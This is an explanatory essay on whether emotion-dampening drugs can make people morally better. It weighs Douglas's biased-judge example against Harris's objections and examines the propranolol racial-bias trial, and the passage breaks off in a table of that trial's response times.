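# Does Dampening Emotions with Drugs Make People Behave Better? The Evidence on Pharmacological Moral Enhancement

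## What moral enhancement means and how its success could be measured

Moral enhancement means deliberately making people morally better. Parents, teachers and priests have always tried to do this through words, example and punishment. Since 2008, philosophers have debated doing it biologically, with pills, hormones, brain stimulation or surgery. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that year that humanity urgently needs such biomedical help. According to Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, they worried that technology has given people enormous power to do harm while their moral psychology has lagged behind, so that they care about the near future and those close to them but neglect distant strangers. Kudlek found that there was still almost no agreement about any aspect of the subject, including what counts as moral enhancement.

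In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas made the more modest proposal that people may permissibly take drugs to weaken certain emotions, such as a strong aversion to some racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. He calls these counter-moral emotions because they interfere with every plausible good motive. Weakening such an emotion without first correcting the person's beliefs or reasoning is an example of direct emotion modulation. Researchers can test the idea now because some existing medicines dampen emotions, including heart drugs that slow the pulse, tranquillisers, antidepressants and drugs that suppress testosterone. Millions of people already take them for other reasons.

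### Better motives or better behaviour

*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) defines a moral enhancement as any intervention that will expectably leave a person with morally better motives or behaviour than she would otherwise have had. "Expectably" means that somebody must have reason to predict the improvement, so the definition includes well-founded attempts that fail but excludes lucky accidents. The definition also implies a comparison with the same person untreated. Nobody can observe this, so researchers instead use a similar group of people who did not get the drug.

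In 2008 Douglas had written only about motives, by which he meant mental states that will cause a person to act if no other motive opposes them. He compared all of a person's future motives with and without the drug, so a pill that removed one hatred and several affections could still make the person's motives worse overall. He explicitly did not claim that the enhanced person would act more morally.

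People can behave well without good motives, and improving their motives does not always improve their behaviour. Kant's example in *From Kant’s Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because fixed prices are good for trade. His customers get honest service, but this does not prove that he cares about honesty. If a drug made him care about his customers, his motives would improve but his prices would stay the same. If it also made him so fond of them that he extended credit to a customer who gambles, his motives would still be better than before, but the gambler's family would be worse off.

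Philosophers disagree about whether changing behaviour is enough. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review by Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, describes several authors who question whether it is if a person's moral reasoning, insight and will stay the same. The doubt is reasonable, since a man too drowsy to hit anyone has not become a better person. But his wife is safer, and for people on the receiving end of violence that is most of what matters. Behaviour is also the more practical target because researchers can count assaults, but have to infer motives from questionnaires, reaction times or sweating palms.

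### What emotions contribute

Whether weakening an emotion helps depends on what the emotion was doing. Emotions signal what matters morally and move people to act on it. When a commuter sees a small child crying alone on a railway platform, unease draws the commuter's attention to the child and prompts the commuter to go over instead of boarding the train. The philosopher Sabine Roeser emphasises the signalling role. *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?* presents her view that sympathy, shame and guilt work rather like perception, letting people register the moral value of a situation directly, before any argument.

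Emotional signals can mislead because people feel more sympathy for an identifiable person than for anonymous patients. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) illustrates this with an observation from the economist Thomas Schelling. Many people will send money if they hear that a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation, but hardly anyone will donate if they hear that without a sales tax the hospitals will decline and a few more patients will die.

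Researchers disagree about how much emotion contributes to moral judgement. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, describe four rival accounts. Some researchers trace moral judgements to gut feelings. Others agree that the judgements are intuitive but attribute them to an unemotional mental mechanism, comparable to grammar, and think emotion comes afterwards. Dual-process theorists think that emotion and conscious reasoning are separate systems behind different kinds of judgement, and a fourth group thinks the two compete in every moral judgement. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, rates the evidence for intuition as fairly strong and the evidence for emotion as weaker, because people often permit acts that upset them and condemn acts they feel nothing about. So a drug could dampen an emotion without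 changing a person's moral opinions. It might still change the person's behaviour if the emotion's main role was to motivate action.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality requires feeling. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it did. He argued that reason can discover that one thing causes another, but the discovery doesn't move us to act unless we already care about one of the two, so motivation has to come from a passion. He also held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains, that people learn what is virtuous or vicious by feeling approval or disapproval. Kant thought that moral requirements are requirements of reason and bind people whatever they happen to want. He gave the example of a philanthropist who has lost all sympathy through grief but still helps others from duty. Yet a good will, according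 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, is compatible with having emotions and even with cultivating some of them to counter temptation. A drug that blunted all feeling should damage morality if Hume was right, but might leave it intact if Kant was. Both could welcome a drug that weakened a hatred. Philosophers still dispute whether a moral judgement can motivate anyone without a desire.

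### From the drug to better conduct

Suppose a company sells a pill to reduce anger, and Ruth, who manages a care home, takes it. Ruth loses her temper with relatives who complain, and she gets back at them by leaving their emails unanswered for weeks. For the pill to make her behave better, the drug must change her emotion, the change in emotion must affect her judgement, and her judgement must affect her choices in a laboratory. Those choices must then carry over to her conduct at work, and the new conduct must be better than the old.

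Any of these steps can fail. The pill may slow her pulse but leave her just as angry. It may calm her without changing her belief that complainers deserve to wait. She may come to think retaliation is wrong and say so on a questionnaire, yet still be just as ready to spend her own money to fine a rude stranger in an experiment. Even if she spares the stranger, the experiment tests her on one afternoon, with ten pounds at stake and a researcher in the next room. She may still behave as she always has back at the home, when it is short of staff and the same resident's daughter phones for the third time that day.

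Suppose, finally, that the drug works and Ruth answers the emails. A few months later, a carer handles a frail resident roughly. Before taking the drug, Ruth would have been angry enough to dismiss him, but now she makes a note and forgets it. Her conduct has changed as the company promised, but the residents are worse off.

The problem at the end was that the pill dampened Ruth's anger in general, including some that was useful. Douglas himself accepts that impulsive aggression may be the right response when one person attacks another in the street. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly argues that changing one mental process with electrical or magnetic methods can improve behaviour in some situations and worsen it in others. For this reason, Earp and colleagues think that increasing or reducing a single emotion is a highly unreliable way to make someone a better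 person. They would rather strengthen the ability to feel the right emotion at the right time, which no pill on the market does.

Some experiments measure moral judgement, meaning what people say is right. Others measure laboratory choice, meaning what people do in an experiment with real stakes. Few measure conduct, which is what people do in everyday life. Results for one may not carry over to another, since Heinzelmann and colleagues report that moral judgement and moral action are only weakly related. One explanation they describe is that, besides judging correctly, a person has to notice that the situation is a moral one, put the moral option ahead of the others, and persist. A drug might act on any of these. It might make it easier for people to do what they already thought right without changing their judgements, so unchanged judgement doesn't prove that a drug has failed. Changed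 judgement is also only weak evidence that it has worked.

### When people disagree about "better"

Sacrificial dilemmas are stories that ask whether someone may harm one person to save several. In two of them, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him.

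People judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, although both sacrifice one person to save five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports responses from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over the countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and support for switching was higher than support for pushing in every country. The visitors selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the ordering of the two cases. In the switch case, the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect, while in the footbridge case the large man's death is the means of saving the five. Pushing him also takes physical force.

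Philosophers disagree about whether those differences matter morally. Utilitarians hold that people ought to do whatever most increases everyone's happiness, counting each person equally, which favours pushing. Kant held that one must never treat a human being merely as a means, which forbids it. Professional philosophers are divided even on the easier case. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll with 1,736 respondents, 63% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13% accepted or leaned towards leaving the trolley alone. The rest were undecided or objected to the question.

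Suppose a drug makes people less willing to push one person to his death to save five others. A utilitarian would have to call this a moral deterioration, since four more people would die, while a Kantian could call it an improvement. Both would be judging the same data, and a larger sample would not resolve their disagreement.

The usual scoring also fails to distinguish between motives. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* follows the common practice of counting "yes, this is acceptable" as the utilitarian answer and "no" as the deontological one, which puts duties before outcomes. A person who would push out of concern for the five gets the same score as a person who does not much mind killing. Social pressure may also affect answers. Awad and colleagues found more willingness to sacrifice in countries where people can easily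 form new relationships. They suggest that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace.

Replacing "moral" with "prosocial", meaning kind, trusting and cooperative, doesn't help either. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, note that writers on moral enhancement typically treat the two as equivalent, but that the philosopher John Harris, a leading critic of Douglas's proposal, rejects this. A person is sometimes obliged to hurt someone, for instance to defend a third party, and extra empathy may make her less likely to do it.

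Other outcomes are much easier to agree on, because hardly anyone defends racially biased sentencing or unprovoked assault. A fall in assaults therefore deserves far more weight than a change in people's answers to trolley problems.

### Reading a drug trial

People who take a pill that is supposed to calm them tend to feel calmer whatever it contains. Placebo-controlled trials therefore compare people who take the drug with people who take a dummy pill that looks the same, usually assigning them at random. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know who is taking which, so their hopes can't influence the answers or the scoring. Blinding is hard to maintain with drugs that act on emotion, because participants who feel drowsy or lose all interest in sex can guess that they are taking the drug.

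Researchers often express the size of a difference between two groups as an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the placebo group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the treated group score above the placebo average at a *d* of 0.5, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect.

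Relative risk is a more natural measure for events that either happen or do not, such as a new conviction for violence. It is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. If 10 of 100 treated men reoffend and 20 of 100 untreated men do, the relative risk is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50. A value of 1.00 means no difference. Relative risk does not show how common the event is without treatment. A fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 also gives 0.50, but it represents far fewer prevented crimes.

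A confidence interval indicates how far chance might have distorted a result. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For the invented trial with 100 men in each group, the interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 1.01. Those data are compatible with a drug that prevents three quarters of the reoffending and, just barely, with one that has no effect. With 1,000 men in each group and the same rates, the interval shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.63, and it is no longer plausible that the drug has no effect.

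Many laboratory studies give healthy students a single dose, and good statistics cannot make the results a reliable guide to years of treatment in other people. The body adapts to many drugs, so the first dose may have an effect that the hundredth does not. Other effects take time to appear, and antidepressants generally take weeks to relieve depression. Students also differ from the people whose emotions cause trouble, since a student who has never hit anyone has little violent anger to lose. Douglas similarly argued that more sympathy might improve a person who feels little of it but would hardly improve someone it already overwhelms. Over years of treatment, people may also skip doses, drink alcohol while on the drug, gain weight, lose a job or start a family, and a study lasting less than a day cannot show how these events affect the results.

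## The biased judge: Douglas's case for weakening harmful emotions and Harris's objections

In 2011, Douglas illustrated his proposal with an invented character, James, a district court judge in a multi-ethnic area. James grew up in a racist environment and knows that emotional responses he acquired as a child still bias his legal thinking. When the defendant is African-American, he is more likely to hint at a guilty verdict when addressing the jurors, or to recommend a harsher sentence. In the example, James could take a drug that would reduce this bias, and Douglas thinks that doing so could well be a moral enhancement.

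Most readers will probably agree, partly because of how Douglas set the case up. James has already recognized his prejudice, which most prejudiced people have not. His aversion serves no useful purpose in a courtroom, and Douglas stipulates that the drug works. Most of the objections start from a way in which real judges or real drugs differ from those in the example.

### The argument behind the pill

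The general argument dates from 2008, and its target was narrow. Some opponents of enhancement held that it would always be wrong for people to use biomedical technology to improve on good health, often because the enhanced would gain at everyone else's expense. A student who makes herself cleverer may take a job that somebody else would have had. Douglas wanted a counterexample, and a person with better motives is a good candidate because the people around her usually benefit. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

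1. People often have bad motives, or motives that could be better.
2. Weakening certain emotions would, for some people in some circumstances, improve their motives overall.
3. Drugs that can do this could plausibly arrive within the next hundred years.
4. Anyone who can improve her motives has a moral reason to do so.
5. If the drug has no side effects, and she takes it freely and for good reasons, nothing outweighs that reason.
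6. So taking the drug would sometimes be permissible.

The second step needs the most argument, because philosophers disagree about which motives are good, and a pill that increased sympathy would not satisfy those who put moral reasoning first. Douglas avoids this dispute by proposing to weaken harmful emotions instead. Racial aversion is a bad motive in its own right. It can also bias a person who is honestly trying to weigh two people's claims, without his noticing, and limit his sympathy for one of them. An impulse to violence can leave a person barely able to think carefully or feel sympathy.

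Douglas suspects that many people would have better motives with less of these two emotions, but he claims only that reducing some emotions would, in some circumstances, be a moral enhancement. That claim is very hard to deny, but it doesn't help much in choosing a drug, as Douglas more or less concedes in a later encyclopedia entry with Lisa Forsberg. The entry describes the philosopher David DeGrazia's proposal to choose targets that every reasonable moral view would accept, including sadism, prejudice against outsiders and impulsivity. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that such agreement extends far beyond the worst moral failures.

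Some followers of Kant would reject the second step. They think only the will can be morally good or bad and that emotions lie outside it, so a drug that changes emotions cannot improve anyone's motives. Douglas answers that an emotion may still corrupt the reasoning through which the will operates, and that removing the emotion may let the person reason properly. A stricter Kantian could say that reasoning open to such corruption was never a true exercise of the will. Douglas admits he has no adequate answer, but he points out that, on the strict view, training oneself out of a racial aversion would not improve one's motives either, a conclusion few people accept.

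Another worry is that a bad reason for taking the drug might undermine any moral improvement it produces. James might take it only because a journalist has started tracking the sentences he hands down and he fears for his career. Douglas replies with the story of a neo-Nazi who goes to an antisemitic rally, is unexpectedly sickened by the other marchers, and comes home with much less hatred of Jews. The neo-Nazi's motives have clearly improved, although he went for racist reasons. By the same logic, James's career worries would not undermine the improvement in his own motives.

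For the fourth step, Douglas compares two people, Smith and Jones, who have the same bad motives. Jones can improve hers by reflecting on her emotions and working to weaken them, and she surely has a reason to do it. Smith can get the same improvement from a pill. If Jones's reason is that better motives would be good for other people, Smith has that reason too.

The thought experiment differs most from real drugs in its fifth step. Douglas assumes that Smith's pill has no effects except the psychological changes needed to improve his motives and whatever follows from those changes. He calls side effects an uninteresting objection, and for his purpose he is right, since one imaginary case is enough to refute the claim that enhancement is always wrong. But side effects matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a real drug.

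Douglas gives an example of how even a drug without side effects could make other people behave worse. Jack and Jim fish in the same depleted bay and each agree to take only twenty fish a day for a month. They can see each other's motives but not each other's catch, and Jim always does whatever has the higher payoff for him. If Jack tends to break his word, Jim gets a payoff of 5 by respecting the quota and 1 by overfishing, so he respects it. If Jack becomes a man who keeps his word, Jim gets 10 by respecting the quota and 11 by overfishing, so he overfishes.

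With slightly different payoffs, the effect reverses. If Sally overfishes, Sam, who fishes with her, gets 1 by respecting the quota and 5 by overfishing. If she respects the quota, he gets 10 by respecting it and 9 by overfishing, so her honesty gives him a reason to be honest too. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement is unlikely to increase free-riding overall. His conclusion depends on which sort of situation is more common in real life, and he gives no estimate of that.

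### Enhancement for everyone

Douglas argued that it is permissible for a person to take a pill, and he doubted that many people would want to. Persson and Savulescu think the survival of humanity may depend on moral enhancement. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they start from the claim that it is easier to do harm than good. Most people with a car could drive it into a crowd any day, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save as many lives. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all the cards stay in place, so removing one makes it fall. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use the destructive power that technology offers. They add that moral education has produced little improvement since Confucius and Socrates compared with the progress of technology.

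The conclusion Persson and Savulescu drew from this in 2008 was much stronger than Douglas's. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes them as saying that safe, effective moral enhancement "would be compulsory". They also want to strengthen some traits, above all altruism and the sense of justice, rather than only weaken others. When Harris warned that this might loosen family ties, they replied that it would do so only where the ties lead to nepotism and other unfair favouritism, and that nobody should regret that.

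Persson and Savulescu accept that the techniques are not imminent and may come too late. Their plan is also much harder to justify than Douglas's, because a drug for James only has to help one person who has a known problem and wants fair trials, while a drug for everybody has to help people with very different emotions, including many who have no excess to remove. The would-be mass murderers who motivate the plan are the people least likely to volunteer, which may be why it tends towards compulsion. According to Douglas and Forsberg, Persson and Savulescu answer that great harm also comes from ordinary failings spread over millions of people, as with climate change, so enhancing some of the population would still help.

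### Can a drug reach a prejudice?

Harris was an unlikely opponent, since he had spent years defending almost every other kind of enhancement. He does not object to a drug that makes people think better in general, but he doubts that anyone can reduce prejudice by acting on the emotion. A fear of spiders may be a brute reaction, but Harris thinks that an aversion to a racial group probably rests on false beliefs about its members, or on a failure to see what is wrong with generalising from a few cases. The obvious remedy for a false belief is education. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past hundred years, and sees no need for a biological method that might have unwanted effects.

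Douglas replies that an aversion can involve a belief without that belief being false. If Ann recoils from Bob because of his race, she must have some belief about what race he is, but she doesn't have to think that people of that race are lazy or dangerous. Psychologists call such quick reactions of fear or disgust implicit racial bias, and Douglas cites research in which their strength was unrelated to whether people held stereotyped beliefs. He also cites brain-imaging work that links the bias to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and the stereotypes to systems involved in reasoning.

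This evidence allows for an aversion with no false belief behind it, but it comes from reactions that psychologists measure in laboratories and does not show what drives a judge's sentences. If James also half believes that black defendants are more likely to reoffend, he has the sort of problem Harris describes, and calming him down will not correct the belief.

Douglas's better reply is that treatments often work without removing the cause. Painkillers relieve pain while the injury remains, and antidepressants can lift a low mood without addressing its cause. Harris's own example of a fear of spiders supports this. In systematic desensitisation, a therapist exposes the patient to things that look more and more like a spider, and the fear can fade even though the patient still believes that spiders are poisonous. A drug might likewise reduce the bodily arousal that some people feel when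 they meet someone of another race, and experimenters have since tried to do this with the heart drug propranolol.

So Harris has not shown that a drug must fail. But a drug could weaken a judge's aversion without correcting the false belief behind it, just as a painkiller dulls pain without healing a broken ankle. The belief could then bring the aversion back when the drug wears off, or lead the judge to make unfair rulings even without the aversion.

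James is an awkward case for Harris because he already knows that his reactions are unjustified, so it is unclear what education could still teach him. Persson and Savulescu agree that education works against racism, but say that realising racism is false does not remove every xenophobic reaction, just as knowing what is right does not make people do it. They suspect that much anti-racism is a façade over hostility that returns when resources become scarce, and they mention the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

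Harris says that the main problem with racism is the behaviour, and that people should recognise their prejudices, learn to be ashamed of them and above all not act on them. James could follow this advice by, for instance, reading the same written directions to every jury and asking a colleague to review his sentences. If that worked, his defendants would be treated fairly even if his feelings did not change.

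Douglas accepts self-management of this sort and thinks that some of it supports his case. He imagines a serial philanderer who stops going to a certain bar and tells his friends, so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. The man changes what he feels by avoiding what triggers it, without correcting any belief, and most people would call this sensible. If so, changing an emotion directly cannot always be wrong. Avoidance is not much use to James, however, because he has to face defendants all day.

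### From dampening to fine-tuning

Harris's more serious objection is that the dispositions behind wickedness are also necessary for virtue. Using an example from the philosopher Peter Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*, he asks whether people could have the feelings that morality requires if they felt no strong aversion to someone who had deliberately tortured or killed a person they loved. Harris doubts that any drug will weaken aversions to the innocent and spare aversions to the wicked, though he says he would welcome one that did.

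Persson and Savulescu think Harris exaggerates, since a moral life does not require a high level of physical aggression or a low level of empathy. They accept that offenders may need to meet with some anger before they change their ways, but say it should be proportionate to the offence and directed only at people who deserve it. They expect a sense of justice to ensure both. A drug that simply reduces anger ensures neither, because it weakens deserved anger along with the rest.

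Douglas concedes most of this. Xenophobia may have no moral use in normal circumstances, but he agrees that many other emotions do harm in one quantity and good in another. People who love their families too much may become unfair to everyone else, but having no such love is hardly better. Strong envy can lead to bad behaviour, but a little can spur someone to a great and worthwhile achievement. The right dose also varies from person to person, because people start with different amounts of each emotion.

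Whether an emotion is harmful also depends on the situation. The aggressive impulse that makes a man step in during a street assault can do harm an hour later, when someone spills beer on him. A judge who feels strongly for the victim may find it hard to give the accused an impartial hearing, but the same sympathy does good that evening, when she decides how much to give to a charity for victims of crime. A pill that lasts eight hours would weaken the emotion in both situations, because the amount of drug in the blood depends on when the person took it, not on what is happening around them.

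For this reason, Douglas says moral enhancement requires fine-tuning certain emotions for each person and in response to circumstances. He rejects removing emotions wholesale from a population. This is a considerable retreat from the idea that a pill could make people morally better by reducing a bad emotion.

Timing would be less of a problem for James than for most people, because courts sit at fixed hours. He could take the drug at breakfast and be free of it by dinner, whereas street assaults happen at unpredictable times. But he would still need a drug that weakened his racial aversion and little else. If it dulled his revulsion in general, he might treat black and white defendants alike but fail to grasp how badly one of them had hurt a child.

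### Blunt instruments and mistaken morals

Douglas responds to the worry about precision by arguing that medicine has the same problem. Almost any treatment does harm if a doctor takes it too far, and many treatments, especially psychiatric ones, are imprecise. Doctors respond by being careful and trying to make treatments more precise, rather than giving up medicine. In the later encyclopedia entry, Douglas and Forsberg add that psychiatrists can often limit the damage by monitoring patients closely and acting when something goes wrong.

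This is a fair point about risk, but monitoring would be much harder here. A patient whose blood pressure falls too low feels faint and tells the doctor, who can check with a cuff. A man whose concern for other people has faded may not notice, or may not mind if he does. His wife, his colleagues and the defendants in his court are best placed to see it. They also bear much of the harm, whereas in ordinary medicine most of it falls on the person who agreed to the treatment.

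According to *Moral Neuroenhancement*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that attempts to bring someone up to the normal range of moral functioning may well succeed, because poor moral functioning often comes from a fairly isolated defect, such as the psychopath's lack of empathy. He thinks attempts to push people above that range are likely to misfire. The distinction is sensible, but Agar's main example is a person who has too little of an emotion, and dampening cannot supply what is missing. It is also not obvious which group James belongs to, because his bias is a specific fault, but one that plenty of normal people share.

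Precision would not solve everything, because people can be wrong about what morality requires. Douglas raises the case of Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality demanded the extermination of the Jews and therefore the suppression of sympathy for them. Himmler might have regarded a drug that deadened this sympathy as a moral enhancement. Even if the drug had no effect on his feelings for anyone else, it would have made him worse. The case is extreme, but anyone who decides which emotions need weakening relies on their own moral views, and few people will think their own views mistaken.

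Douglas accepts that if most people who tried to improve themselves or others had badly mistaken morals, or used the techniques recklessly, attempts at direct emotion modulation would typically make people worse. He admits that the record includes some alarming episodes, such as lobotomy and the brain implants of the Yale physiologist José Delgado. But he also points to ordinary childhood discipline, in which parents punish hitting and reward sharing, and to some aggressive people's habit of avoiding whatever provokes them. Both can change emotions without improving anyone's reasoning, and it is far from clear that they have led to moral decline.

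Douglas argues that to justify a general rule against direct modulation, a critic would have to show that such attempts typically backfire. That would take a detailed historical study, which nobody had undertaken when Douglas wrote. The critic could instead argue that future attempts will go worse than past ones, perhaps because new techniques will tempt people into recklessness, but Harris had done neither.

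Putting the burden of proof on the critic makes sense if the question is whether direct modulation is always, or even usually, wrong. It makes less sense when a doctor is deciding whether to offer James a particular drug. Regulators expect a manufacturer to show that its medicine works, even if nobody has proved that medicines of that type usually fail. Good parenting also tells us little about pills, because a parent sees the child every day, can tell a shove from a game, and can stop punishing when the child is sorry.

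### What the drug leaves in place

Later critics have questioned whether drugs should target a single emotion. *The limits of direct modulation of emotion for moral enhancement* (2021) argues that an emotion belongs to a network of other dispositions and responses, and that a person's concerns and goals underlie this network and influence how they see a situation. If a drug weakens one emotion and leaves the rest unchanged, the same concerns and goals will keep producing other bad motives.

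Suppose James still wants the approval of the people he grew up with. The drug removes the unease he feels when a black defendant walks in, but he still pictures his old neighbours reading about the sentence in the local paper. He now feels proud of being tough, or impatient with the defence lawyer, and gives the same sentence. Douglas's comparison with a fear of spiders then looks weaker, because people with a phobia usually get nothing from it and would love to be rid of it, whereas a racial aversion may fit well with much else that a person values.

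This argument rests on a theory of emotion, and no trial supports it. Researchers could test its prediction that a drug may reduce a measured reaction to other races without changing how the person taking it treats real people. The argument will apply more strongly in some cases than in others. If James's aversion is a leftover from childhood, unconnected with anything he now cares about, weakening it might be enough.

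Kudlek (2019), in *The Role of Emotion Modulation in Moral Bioenhancement Debate*, raises a similar doubt, drawing on evolutionary psychology. On the theory Kudlek discusses, emotions are evolved programs that coordinate other parts of the mind. Fear, for example, redirects attention and readies the body to run. Changing one such program could have widespread effects, which may not be the ones that advocates expect. Kudlek states this conclusion conditionally, and much depends on whether the theory is right.

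In a recent defence, *I Feel I Need to Think about It*, Huang (2025) argues that emotions can carry moral information, so an intervention that elicits the right emotion may give people knowledge they could not otherwise get. Huang distinguishes emotions from moods, and thinks the critics' worries apply only to interventions that alter moods directly. This argument supports arousing emotions more than dampening them. If an emotion carries information, weakening it loses some of that information, which helps only when the information is false, as it was in James's case. A tranquilliser that leaves someone placid all afternoon also seems to change their mood, so the critics' worries may apply to it even on Huang's view.

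Harris also objects that moral enhancement would take away what he calls, after Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the freedom to fall. He sees no virtue in doing what one must, so he would not count good behaviour as a moral achievement if a drug had made wrongdoing impossible. Douglas replies that weakening an aversion or a temptation removes an obstacle and leaves a person freer to act on his own judgement. This fits James, and would also fit a sex offender who wants to be rid of his desires. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, however, that an intervention that only blocked bad actions might leave all of a person's immoral motives in place, so it would not morally enhance him by Douglas's 2008 definition. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Enharrisment*, similarly deny that their imaginary God Machine, which prevents people from doing serious wrong, is a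 moral enhancement, although they think it might be justified for the sake of well-being.

Verkiel (2017) thinks this reply misses Harris's point. Douglas considers how many options a person has left, while Harris cares about how well the person chooses, including the thought that goes into the choice. With the sort of intervention Douglas defends, James would hand down fairer sentences without getting any better at working out what is fair. Verkiel concludes that this sort of intervention is neither moral nor immoral, and calls it amoral enhancement.

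A defendant who gets three years instead of five benefits regardless of what philosophers call the change in James. But the criticism matters for later cases. If James has lost only one reaction, he is no better prepared for the next prejudice, perhaps against homeless defendants, and he will need somebody to point it out to him. However, he understood his bias before he took the drug, so in his case he had already done at least some of the moral thinking.

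Douglas has since moved some way towards his critics. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, he, Earp and Savulescu respond to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who says that a reader of Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgemental, whereas someone who takes a pill only has a change of sentiment. They ask about a person who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that makes the moral lessons more apparent. They now think a drug has the best chance when it assists ordinary moral learning, leaves people able to reflect critically on what they seem to have learned, and is taken with valid consent after thorough research into its risks and benefits. For James, that might mean taking it for a few months while he reviews his old sentences with a colleague. They would not claim that any drug then available met all these conditions.

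## Propranolol and racial bias

The biased judge in Douglas's example needs a drug that weakens a racial aversion. An Oxford team of psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers reported something close to one in *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2012). They gave white volunteers a single dose of propranolol, a common heart medicine, and concluded that it had abolished the volunteers' implicit racial bias, as measured by a computer test. The team included Savulescu, who advocates moral enhancement for everyone.

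### Why a heart drug might affect prejudice

When something frightens a person, nerves release noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that helps prepare the body to fight or run away. The heart beats faster, the pupils widen and the airways open. Noradrenaline causes some of these changes by attaching to beta receptors on the surface of cells. Propranolol blocks those receptors, so noradrenaline has less effect and the heart slows. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and for people who tremble before a concert or a speech.

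Propranolol also acts in the brain. *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions* (Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016) describes imaging studies in which single doses reduced the amygdala's response to emotional pictures and faces. Earlier research had found that white people whose amygdala responded more strongly to unfamiliar black faces also tended to show more implicit bias. If part of that bias is momentary alarm, a drug that dampens alarm might reduce it. The team expected no change in the opinions people state openly, which they thought depended less on emotion.

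This theory fits badly with an earlier finding that a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain still showed the usual racial bias on the computer test. Terbeck and colleagues suggested that other parts of such a patient's brain may compensate. Another possibility is that propranolol works through the body, because a person whose heart doesn't race may feel less afraid. Terbeck's team proposed repeating the experiment with nadolol, a beta-blocker that acts mainly outside the brain.

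### How the test produces a score

The test was the race version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In the matching pairing, black faces and bad words share one key, while white faces and good words share the other. In the mismatching pairing, black faces go with good words and white faces with bad ones. Somebody who associates black people with bad things should find the matching pairing easier and respond faster.

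The score for each person is roughly:

*IAT score* = (average time on mismatching pairings − average time on matching pairings) ÷ standard deviation of that person's response times

Someone who averages 850 milliseconds (ms) on the mismatching pairings and 700 ms on the matching ones, with a standard deviation of 200 ms, scores 0.75. A score of zero means the pairing made no difference, and a negative score means the person was faster when black faces were paired with good words. Each wrong answer is counted as taking the average time for correct answers plus 600 ms.

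The score is relative, so a person who dislikes black people can get the same score as one who feels neutral about them but especially warm towards white people. Terbeck and colleagues acknowledge that propranolol might have reduced either the dislike or the warmth. Only a reduction in dislike would count as weakening an aversion.

### The 2012 experiment

The 36 volunteers were mostly students, with an average age of about 22. In a double-blind trial, half took a capsule with 40 mg of propranolol and half took a placebo. After 70 minutes they rated how warmly they felt towards black people, white people and several other groups. They took the IAT two hours after the capsule. By then, the average pulse had fallen by about nine beats a minute on propranolol and two on placebo.

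The average IAT score was 0.26 in the propranolol group and 1.02 in the placebo group. The difference was statistically significant and, with a *d* of 0.8, large by the usual rule of thumb. About a third of the people on propranolol had negative scores, compared with nobody on placebo. The drug had no detectable effect on stated prejudice.

"Abolished" is too strong a word, because failing to find a bias in 18 people does not show that it has gone. The 95% confidence interval for the propranolol group's average runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with no bias but also with quite a lot. In the main trials, excluding practice trials, people on the drug were still 66 ms faster on the matching pairings, although that gap was not statistically significant.

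The placebo group's average score is also very high. *Race Guides Attention in Visual Search*, an unrelated study in which 78 people took a race IAT, reports an average of 0.21 and a highest score of 0.95. The Oxford placebo group's average was above even that highest score. Differences in scoring or in the people tested may explain some of this. But if chance had put unusually high scorers in the placebo group, the propranolol group would have looked less biased even if the drug did nothing. Testing everyone before they took the capsule would have helped to rule this out, but the team tested them only afterwards.

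### Where the difference came from

The response times behind the scores make the result harder to interpret:

| | Placebo | Propranolol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairings | 703 ms | 789 ms | 86 ms slower |
| Mismatching pairings | 866 ms | 821 ms | 46 ms faster |
| Gap between them | 163 ms | 32 ms | 131 ms smaller |

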